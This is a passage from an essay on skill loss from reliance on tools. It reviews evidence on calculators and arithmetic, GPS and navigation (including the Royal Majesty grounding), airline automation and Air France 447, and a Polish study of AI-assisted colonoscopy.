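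The contest shows that a skilled person with a simple tool can stay ahead of a skilled person with a more advanced one. Both contestants were people using tools, so the result isn't evidence that people were still ahead of machines. *Stars and Stripes* called Wood's calculator the most up-to-date electric machine the US government used. But the Army already had ENIAC, which could do 5,000 additions a second and would have needed a hundredth of a second to add Matsuzaki's 50 numbers, once someone had punched them onto cards.

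The abacus probably lost its lead when people no longer had to enter numbers by hand for every calculation. Computers could store a bank's accounts and add them up repeatedly without anyone entering them again. For everyday sums, the calculator's advantage was that a beginner could use it without years of practice. Edmonds (1984) wrote that people at work and in daily life invariably used a calculator for complicated sums. Some people still learn the abacus for its own sake. In *Today's students compete using ancient skills*, Kim (2013) photographed a student at the 31st Soroban (Japanese abacus) Contest in Tokyo.

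### Calculators in school

Teachers worried that children with calculators would never learn to do arithmetic without them. Researchers tested this many times by giving calculators to some classes and not to others that studied the same material.

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 reports from 1969 to 1982, which yielded 529 effect sizes for achievement and attitudes. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal in 1986, and their article became the standard reference. Hembree separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not, which distinguishes assisted performance from unaided skill.

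| Students who had used calculators in class | Tested without a calculator | Tested with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | No clear effect | Better at calculation and problem solving |
| Average ability | Better at both, except in Grade 4 | Better at both |
| High ability | No clear effect | Better at problem solving only |

The middle column matters most for never-skilling, and its results are mostly reassuring. The average student became slightly better at arithmetic on paper. Students with calculators also liked mathematics more and were more confident in their ability, which might explain why they learned more.

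Grade 4, when children are nine or ten, was an exception, as sustained calculator use in that year appeared to damage basic skills. American children at that age are learning to multiply and divide large numbers on paper, so the calculator may have replaced practice when they needed it most. But Hembree compared many grades and outcomes, so one bad result could also be chance.

Later reviews were similarly favourable. Hembree and Dessart added nine studies in 1992 without changing their conclusions. Brian Smith's 1997 meta-analysis of 24 newer studies found no harm to pencil-and-paper skills, although he missed several relevant studies. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that students who had used calculators in class did better on tests that allowed them. Results were mixed on tests without calculators, but calculator use did not hinder the development of skills.

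These findings apply to calculators used alongside ordinary teaching. Students in the experiments still learned the methods on paper, and most used the calculator for only part of one school year. The experiments do not show what would happen to children who had calculators from age five and never learned long division. Hembree also had few studies of the first three years of school, when children learn to add.

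Newer research is less reassuring. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites several studies that link greater calculator use to weaker mathematical skills. That could be because students who are bad at arithmetic rely more on calculators. The paper's own experiments give this explanation little support, since students with better number skills used the calculator about as often as the others. But the researchers had put a calculator on everyone's screen, and the same students might behave differently at home.

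LaCour and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how to combine calculators with learning. Pyke and LeFevre taught people an invented arithmetic of letters, in which A + 2 = C. Some participants had two seconds to try to recall each answer before using a calculator. Pyke and LeFevre concluded in their 2011 paper that using a calculator need not undermine people's recall of such facts. Similarly, students using AI tutors seemed to learn more when they attempted a problem before getting help.

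### Has mental arithmetic declined?

The school experiments compare students from the same period, so they can't show whether a population has become worse at arithmetic. To find that out, researchers would need to give similar tests to comparable groups over several decades, starting before pocket calculators were common.

The evidence falls well short of this. LaCour and colleagues say that university students' mathematical abilities appear to be declining, and cite three studies. One, a 2014 report by LeFevre and colleagues, found that young Canadian adults became less fluent at arithmetic between 1993 and 2005. Another, by Mulhern and Wylie, compared the number skills of psychology students in 1992 and 2002.

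Both comparisons cover about a decade and start long after calculators became common. The later groups may still have used calculators more as children, since someone aged 20 in 1993 started school in the late 1970s, while someone aged 20 in 2005 started around 1990. But teaching and the mix of people who went to university also changed over those years, and any of these changes could have caused a decline in arithmetic. LaCour and colleagues consider a controlled experiment on the question prohibitive or impossible because calculators are everywhere.

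Governments did not keep good records either. In Hansard's *School leavers illiteracy and innumeracy*, a British member of parliament asked what percentage of school leavers were innumerate in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980. The minister replied that the information was not available.

Arithmetic skill before calculators is also easy to overestimate. A British government inquiry into mathematics teaching (Cockcroft, 1982) found that many adults had a "hesitant grasp" of quite simple mathematics, and most of them had left school before pocket calculators existed. Kojima describes Japanese shopkeepers who used the abacus even to add 37 and 48, although he had no doubt that they could do it in their heads.

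Some groups therefore probably got worse at mental arithmetic, but there is no good estimate of how large the decline was or how much of it calculators caused.

### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

People who cannot match a calculator might still notice when its answer is absurd. LaCour and colleagues tested this with American university students, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. The students solved problems with an on-screen calculator that the researchers had programmed to give some wrong answers.

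In the first experiment, 120 students had the rigged calculator, which added 15 per cent to the right answer on two problems. In the second, with another 120 students, it added 120 per cent on the same problems and made other kinds of error on two more. The researchers counted students as suspicious of the calculator if they re-entered the whole calculation or gave the right answer despite what it showed. The table covers only students who used the calculator for the problem.

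| Problem | Right answer | Answer shown | Suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | About 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Students could have rejected the 60 at a glance, because the difference between a number ending in 4 and one ending in 2 must end in 2. Only four of the 120 students in the first experiment mentioned any suspicion when asked for feedback at the end, compared with 47 in the second experiment.

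Knowing mathematics helped people notice. LaCour and colleagues tested this knowledge with 28 questions on topics such as fractions and probability. They estimated that students who got ten more questions right had about seven times the odds of becoming suspicious in the first experiment, and about three times the odds in the second.

A familiar context also helped students notice errors when the calculator's answer was implausible. Some students saw a bare subtraction, and others had to work out their grandmother's age in 1994 from her year of birth. The context made no detectable difference when the calculator showed 60, which is a plausible age. When it showed 114, students given the grandmother problem were much more likely to become suspicious. In the problems without a story, the larger error was not clearly easier to spot than the smaller one.

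Two other changes did not help. In the first experiment, some students had to wait four seconds for each answer, which might have encouraged them to work it out themselves, but they were no more suspicious than the others. In the third experiment, LaCour and colleagues offered 122 students the chance to win a gift card for good performance. These students did better on the mathematics questions than the earlier students, but were no better at spotting the calculator's errors.

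The experiments may understate how many students noticed something odd. Students would not be counted as suspicious if they had doubts but neither retyped the calculation nor changed the answer, and a student who thinks a program is still in testing might not bother to report a fault. Some students did the easier sums without the calculator, so its errors could not mislead them.

Even people who are good at estimating may trust a calculator more than their own estimates. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 study by Reys and colleagues in which good estimators, both students and adults, checked their estimates on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. They usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong.

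Many other people lack the skill. Craghead also reports that in multiple-choice American national tests, only 24 per cent of 13-year-olds picked the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8. Both fractions are close to 1, so the sum is close to 2.

### Why calculators are safe to rely on

The rigged calculators showed that users mostly don't watch for errors and catch them, so such checking can't explain why people have kept control of calculation. With a normal calculator, users hardly need to check. Suppose a calculator gives one wrong answer in a million and its user would catch a fifth of such errors. By the synergy condition, the user does more good than harm only if they change fewer than one right answer in five million to a wrong one. Nobody is that careful, so it is sensible to accept the calculator's answer.

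Calculators have faults. In the manual for its HP-15C, HP warns that taking the square root of 10 fifty times and then squaring the result fifty times gives 1 instead of 10. After fifty square roots, the true value is about 1.000000000000002. The calculator keeps only ten digits, so it rounds this to 1, and squaring 1 always gives 1. In *Florida [Casio] Calculators Give Wrong Answers*, Nick (2000) relayed a *Washington Post* report on a calculator hobbyists' website. Florida had issued calculators for a state test and banned students from bringing their own. Typing 3 × 3 × 3 too quickly on the issued calculators could give 81 instead of 27.

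People can manage such faults because they can check the results, either by multiplying a quotient by the divisor or by repeating the sum on another calculator. The second calculator has to be independent, because another of Florida's calculators might have made the same mistake, and any calculator that rounds to ten digits will fail HP's example. Not every user has to check. The same keystrokes give the same wrong answer on every calculator of the same model, so one careful user can discover a fault and warn the rest.

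A rough estimate is quicker but catches only large errors. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* gives the example of someone who enters ten prices, each below $1.00, and gets a total of $110.40, which must be wrong because the total should be under $10. But for 6,766 ÷ 12, rounding each number to its first digit gives 7,000 ÷ 10 = 700, which is closer to the rigged answer of 648 than to the right one.

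People can also specify a calculation completely. 6,766 ÷ 12 has only one right answer, whatever the user's wishes or circumstances. The remaining risk is that people enter the wrong calculation. LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25². By convention, the square applies only to the 5.25, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second experiment got this right, although the calculator worked correctly on this problem. Most of the students multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator and then gave a positive answer because they did not know the convention.

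Mathematicians and computer scientists have noticed similar problems. Quinn (2009), a mathematician at Virginia Tech, observed that many students could do impressive multistep calculations but could not write down or describe the expression they were evaluating. Thimbleby (2000), who has one degree in physics and two in computing, was baffled by a calculator that a primary school had recommended to its pupils. So people can often be wrong even when they use a machine that is nearly always right.

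The person using a calculator decides what to calculate and what to do with the result. A builder who uses a calculator to work out how much concrete a floor needs still decides whether to build the floor. De Prony's mathematicians had the same kind of control over their human computers, and they did not need to be faster at addition than the computers to keep it.

The calculator is a fair precedent for another tool only if the tool's user can state the task completely and still decides what the tool works on and what happens to the results. People must also have an independent way to check the results that takes much less work than doing the task without the tool. A few people checking samples is enough if the tool is almost never wrong, as with calculators, but someone has to check each result that matters if it is often wrong. Even a tool that is rarely wrong needs some checking, because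 otherwise nobody would know how often it is wrong.

AI systems meet these conditions only for some tasks. A mathematical proof that a separate program can check line by line comes close, even if no person can follow it. Medical diagnosis does not meet them, since GPT-5 was wrong in nearly a quarter of the kidney cases in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, and doctors have no check like multiplying back to find out which ones. An AI agent that chooses its own intermediate goals and acts on them is even less like a calculator, because its user has handed over some decisions that calculator users always kept.

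## Navigation aids on land, at sea and in the air

Unaided skill can matter in navigation even when the machine is much better than the person. Someone whose calculator breaks can usually wait and find another, but a pilot whose autopilot switches off has to fly the aircraft at once, and a hunter whose satellite receiver freezes far from home has to find another way back. Accident investigators have recorded in detail what people did when such machines failed.

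### Satellite navigation and memory for places

In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues tested what people learn about a route when they follow GPS, the American satellite navigation system. One group walked six routes with GPS, another walked them with paper maps, and a third walked them unaided after an experimenter had led them along each route once. At each destination, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had walked the routes before.

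GPS was also inferior to the paper map, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The researchers thought that people were unfamiliar with the devices, that the screen was often too small to show the user's location and destination together, and that people stared at it instead of looking around. Larger screens and years of practice may have solved the first two problems, but not the third. A later experiment, *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, found that people whose tool displayed the route remembered the scenes along it less well than people who had a paper map with no route marked.

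These experiments show that guided people learn less about the places they pass through, but not that they get worse at finding their way elsewhere. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) investigated that possibility in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal, then tested them in two virtual mazes without GPS.

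In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform, with mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. This often misled participants who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids, but those who had learned where the path lay in relation to the pyramids could still find it.

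People with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). Each of these correlations accounts for only about 5 to 7 per cent of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 correlations between GPS habits and performance. Nine were statistically significant, more than chance would usually produce, and all nine were in the expected direction.

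Poor navigators may choose to use GPS more, which would produce the same correlations without any loss of skill. Dahmani and Bohbot considered this unlikely because people who had used GPS more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to how well people navigated. They had no clear relationship with any result in the second maze, and in the first maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but made more mistakes on the later trials. Poor navigators could therefore have used GPS more without rating themselves as poor.

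A follow-up about three years later offers better evidence on cause, but only 13 of the 50 participants returned. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime declined most on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). These effects are large, but one or two people could account for much of them in such a small group. The results also don't match the earlier ones very well. In the full group, greater lifetime GPS use was associated with worse performance on the first trial and had no clear relationship with the second. In the follow-up, GPS use was associated with decline on the second trial and had no clear relationship with change on the first.

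Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions. People probably practice navigating less when they use GPS, so some loss of skill is plausible, but nobody has reliably estimated its size. Four years later, *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) still described research on GPS use and unaided navigation as scarce. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of driving with or without GPS and test them before and after.

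### Inuit hunters in Igloolik

Unlike most drivers in Montreal, the Inuit hunters of Igloolik, an island settlement in the Canadian Arctic, were expert navigators. *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta, 2003) describes how they found their way across flat land and moving sea ice by wind direction, snowdrifts, stars, tides and remembered place names. They rarely used maps or compasses, and a magnetic compass works badly so close to the magnetic pole.

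GPS receivers arrived in the mid-1990s. By 1998 about 40 hunters owned one, though only 20 to 30 were using it or learning to. In winter the screen froze within seconds, and hunters had to keep the batteries warm under several layers of clothing. In a chapter, Aporta and Eric Higgs report that use varied with experience. Older people who had grown up on the land generally did not use GPS, and knowledgeable hunters used it as a supplement. Younger hunters who knew less of the older methods relied on it more.

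The experienced hunters often combined traditional navigation with GPS. In February 2001, a hunter had to leave a sled on one of the flattest parts of the Melville Peninsula. Two days later he led his group back to within 0.9 kilometres of it, using the snowdrifts and the only hill on the horizon. He then asked Aporta, who had stored the sled's position in a GPS receiver, to lead the rest of the way. Without GPS, the hunter would have searched for the sled in circles.

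During a walrus hunt in thick fog, a GPS receiver pointed straight to Igloolik. An elder called Satuqsi had already worked out roughly where the settlement was from floating ice that he recognised as newly broken from the coast. He agreed with the direction but insisted on following the shore, since he expected ice along the direct route. George Qulaut, who was driving the boat, later said that "both were correct all the time", but that following the GPS would have left them stuck. Over many trips, a crew with a receiver and an elder should do better than a crew with only one of them. The receiver saves fuel in open water and works in fog that would make most hunters stop and wait, and the elder knows about ice that the receiver cannot detect.

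This advantage may not outlast the people who learned to navigate without GPS. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* reports that many of the residents who knew the older methods best were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land. The older skills were already declining before GPS. Inuit families in the region had been moving into permanent settlements since 1959, and their children spent their days at school instead of travelling with hunters. Snowmobiles replaced dog teams, whose slower, quieter travel had given adults time to teach. Several fatal and near-fatal accidents had alarmed the community in the 1990s, when few people had GPS receivers.

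The Igloolik Research Centre responded with GPS courses that also taught traditional navigation, hoping that young people's fascination with GPS would lead them to the older skills. Aporta saw signs of more interest in both, but nobody formally evaluated the courses.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives a detailed account of the voyage.

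Shortly after departure, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, a separate system that used radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile. Within the next half hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, but it did so for more than 33 hours.

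The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total. From then on, its small screen displayed "SOL" and "DR", which meant it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimated position as if it had come from satellites.

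The captain visited the bridge several times and saw that the electronic map on the radar screen and the positions on the paper chart both matched the planned route. Both depended on the same GPS receiver, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Several other checks did not depend on that receiver.

| Independent check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Loran-C | The officers treated it as a backup and plotted every position from GPS |
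| First buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy, but could not identify it by eye because of glare |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it, but told the captain that he had |
| High red lights, probably on Nantucket's radio towers | Lookouts reported them, and the second officer took no action |
| Blue and white water straight ahead | A lookout reported it, and the second officer took no action |
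| Radar with a 12-mile range | The second officer had reduced the range to 6 miles, and Nantucket was less than 10 miles away at the end |

The red lights should have been alarming, because the towers are about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and are not normally visible from there. The second officer said he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He used the receiver to decide what he must have seen, so he could no longer use the buoy to check the receiver.

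The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship had been drifting off course for more than a day by then. When the captain had both systems checked after the grounding, Loran-C gave the ship's true position and GPS was wrong by at least 15 miles.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them in it, the design of the equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. Lost skill played little part, since identifying a buoy and comparing two numbers are easy for a trained officer, and the captain had been at sea for 32 years. The officers could have found the mistake by using a source of information that did not depend on GPS, even if they could not navigate better than GPS themselves.

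### Why the US Navy teaches navigation by the stars

Stars are an independent source of this kind. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon. That angle and the time of the measurement place the ship somewhere on a large circle on the Earth's surface, and circles from other stars cross it at the ship's position. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the circle by one nautical mile. A good navigator can usually find the ship's position to within a mile or two, which is far less accurate than GPS but easily accurate enough to have saved the Royal Majesty.

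The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015. The Navy had already resumed celestial training for ships' navigators a few years earlier. Its main reason was that an enemy could interfere with GPS. Satellite signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming). A more sophisticated transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver calculate a false position (spoofing).

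Both have since become common near war zones. The International Air Transport Association reported that incidents in which aircraft lost their GPS signal rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected that false satellite positions had caused the grounding. Spoofing can be harder to notice than the Royal Majesty's failure, because a spoofed receiver may show no warning.

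Celestial navigation is a limited remedy because it requires a clear sky and a visible horizon, and an officer who learned it in a few hours of lessons needs regular practice to stay competent. It also helps only if someone compares the result with GPS before there is any reason to suspect a fault. Automatic backups can make that comparison continuously, but they also need maintenance. The United States shut down Loran-C in 2010, partly because GPS had made it seem unnecessary.

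### Manual flying after years of automation

Unlike ships' officers, pilots may have only seconds to take over. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight management computer follows the route, and a display called the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. A pilot can fly by hand with some of these systems still on, so "manual flying" covers tasks of very different difficulty.

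*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British airline in a simulator. They had to approach a runway in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. At the height where they had to decide whether to land, they could not see the runway, so they had to climb away. An examiner rated 78 per cent as good and 22 per cent as tolerable but weak. All had just passed their annual licence check, which suggests that pilots who pass it can differ widely in skill.

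Recent practice predicted how well the pilots flew, but total flying hours did not. Allowing for total hours, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier speed on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). They also made smaller or less frequent control movements, which is a sign of skill. Long experience of older, less automated aircraft had a weaker effect on how pilots moved the controls and no detectable effect on how accurately they flew.

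*Flying the Needles*, another simulator study, had similar results. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew worse by hand than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Neither study measured the same pilots before they began to use automation, so both infer a loss of skill from differences between pilots. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may also enjoy it and so do it more often. But this explains the gap between long-haul and short-haul pilots less well, since long-haul pilots have fewer chances to practise whether they enjoy it or not.

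In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked which parts of manual flying skill pilots retain. They based their hypothesis on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising faults.

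Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers told the co-pilot, who was working with them, to carry out instructions but not to point out problems. They also switched off the warnings that normally report an instrument failure. The table gives some of the results from tests with the relevant automation off.

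| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Stay at the right altitude when one altimeter was faulty | 12 of 16 pilots |
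| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 pilots |

The first two rows mainly test hand-eye skill, and the pilots had kept most of it, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. The other rows test tasks that require more thought. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the whole arrival and approach without the flight management computer and made no significant error. Most could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally did for them.

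When an instrument failed, the pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check the failed instrument against the others. In the airspeed test, half the pilots triggered the stall warning between four and 13 times.

The researchers also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they stop paying attention. That is plausible but unproven, because inattentive pilots might make more mistakes at any task, even if they had lost no skill. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so it cannot show how much better these pilots once were.

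### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 faced a situation much like the test with false airspeeds. Their Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

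The aircraft was still flying normally, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The standard response was to set the aircraft's angle and engine power to known safe values. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots identified the problem. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

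The stall warning was confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose could raise the measured speed enough for the warning to return, so the correct action could seem to make things worse.

In its final report in 2012, the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded that the pilot's control inputs had destabilised the aircraft and that the crew had failed to connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure or to recognise the stall. It also criticised the training, the way information appeared in the cockpit, and the aviation authorities' slow response to earlier incidents with the same probes. The pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there, and the BEA did not find that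 they had once been able to handle this situation and had since lost the skill.

Air France 447 is therefore better evidence of never-skilling than of deskilling. Because the autopilot flew nearly all of every cruise, pilots had little chance to learn how an airliner handles in thin air, and the airline had not trained them to fly in those conditions by hand. Crews kept control in the other incidents the BEA examined in which airspeed readings failed on similar aircraft in cruise, so the accident does not show that pilots in general had become helpless.

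### Practice by rule

Regulators and employers decide how much training airline pilots must do, whereas most people who lose a skill to a machine can choose whether to practise it. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. A rule it issued that November required American airlines, by March 2019, to give their pilots simulator training in flying without reliable airspeed, recovering from a full stall, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. Many simulators had to be improved first, because they did not accurately reproduce how an aircraft behaves in a stall.

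The FAA's 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, advises airlines to specify when their pilots should fly by hand and to train them to monitor the aircraft as well as control it. European regulators have issued similar rules and advice. Airliners also carry standby instruments in case the main displays fail. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, which would show a stall directly so that pilots would not have to infer it from other readings.

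The evidence supports regular practice, but it also suggests that what pilots practise matters. In Casner and colleagues' tests, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which teaches pilots to recognise little beyond those. Hand-flying with the flight director on may not help much either, because the pilot follows its instructions.

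Practice on real flights also has risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had set the flight director incorrectly and ended up too high. The pilot could not stabilise the aircraft, and its tail struck the runway and suffered substantial damage. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called manual flying a "catch 22", because they risked making mistakes when they did it but would lose skill without it. Simulators avoid most of this danger, but they cost money, and pilots in a simulator know that a failure is coming.

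### The safety gains

The pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment made fewer errors with automation than without it. During arrivals, they missed their assigned altitude in one of 48 attempts with the full automatic system, compared with five of 48 when flying by hand without the flight director. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also contributed to this improvement, but it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

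Safety can improve even while pilots get worse at taking over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots have to take over in an emergency once in 10,000 flights and fail 1 per cent of the time. That causes one accident per million flights. If better automation reduces the emergencies to one in a million flights, but pilots are so out of practice that they fail 20 per cent of the time, accidents fall to one in five million flights. If training kept the failure rate at 1 per cent, accidents would fall to one in 100 million. This example shows why airlines can reasonably rely on automation and still pay for practice.

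The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", because a more reliable machine gives its operator less practice for the emergencies that remain. The aviation industry has limited the damage because it knows many of the situations in which pilots may have to take over, can reproduce them in simulators, and can ground pilots who fail the test. The Royal Majesty's officers faced a different difficulty, because nobody told them they had to take over and their skill was of no use until they noticed something was wrong.

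## Skill loss among experienced professionals

Unlike the studies of airline pilots, a study of doctors in Poland measured their skill both before and after they started using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians apart from the Polish study.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the live video during the examination. In randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average.

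Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopies find fewer adenomas when they work without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from about three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

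| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk had not expected such a large and consistent drop.

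The doctors may have missed mainly small growths. They found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a substantial change could have gone undetected.

### Other explanations for the fall

The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier and more tired. That is possible, but their workload increased less than these figures imply. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The study did not count screening examinations,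 so the doctors may have done little more work overall.

The suspension is a bigger problem for the comparison of patients, because people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio from 0.70. But the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences between the two groups.

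The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, the women account for about two thirds of the overall shortfall, although they did only about a quarter of the later examinations. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because nobody had picked these centres for their high rates.

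The examinations with AI give the strongest reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. If they had only become worse at working without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they used to do alone. An earlier randomised trial found that the same system raised the detection rate by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 to about 34 per cent. With AI, they reached only 25.3 per cent. If the AI also raised detection by a fifth in Poland, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21 per cent of these patients without it, close to the 22.4 per cent they found on days without AI. A change in the patients or the working conditions could then explain the whole fall, without any loss of skill.

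Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, suggesting that regular use of AI made the doctors worse and that the AI then made up for only part of the loss. They suspect the same thing happened in the randomised trials, where doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Their unaided results may therefore have been worse than normal, which would have made the AI look more helpful than it was.

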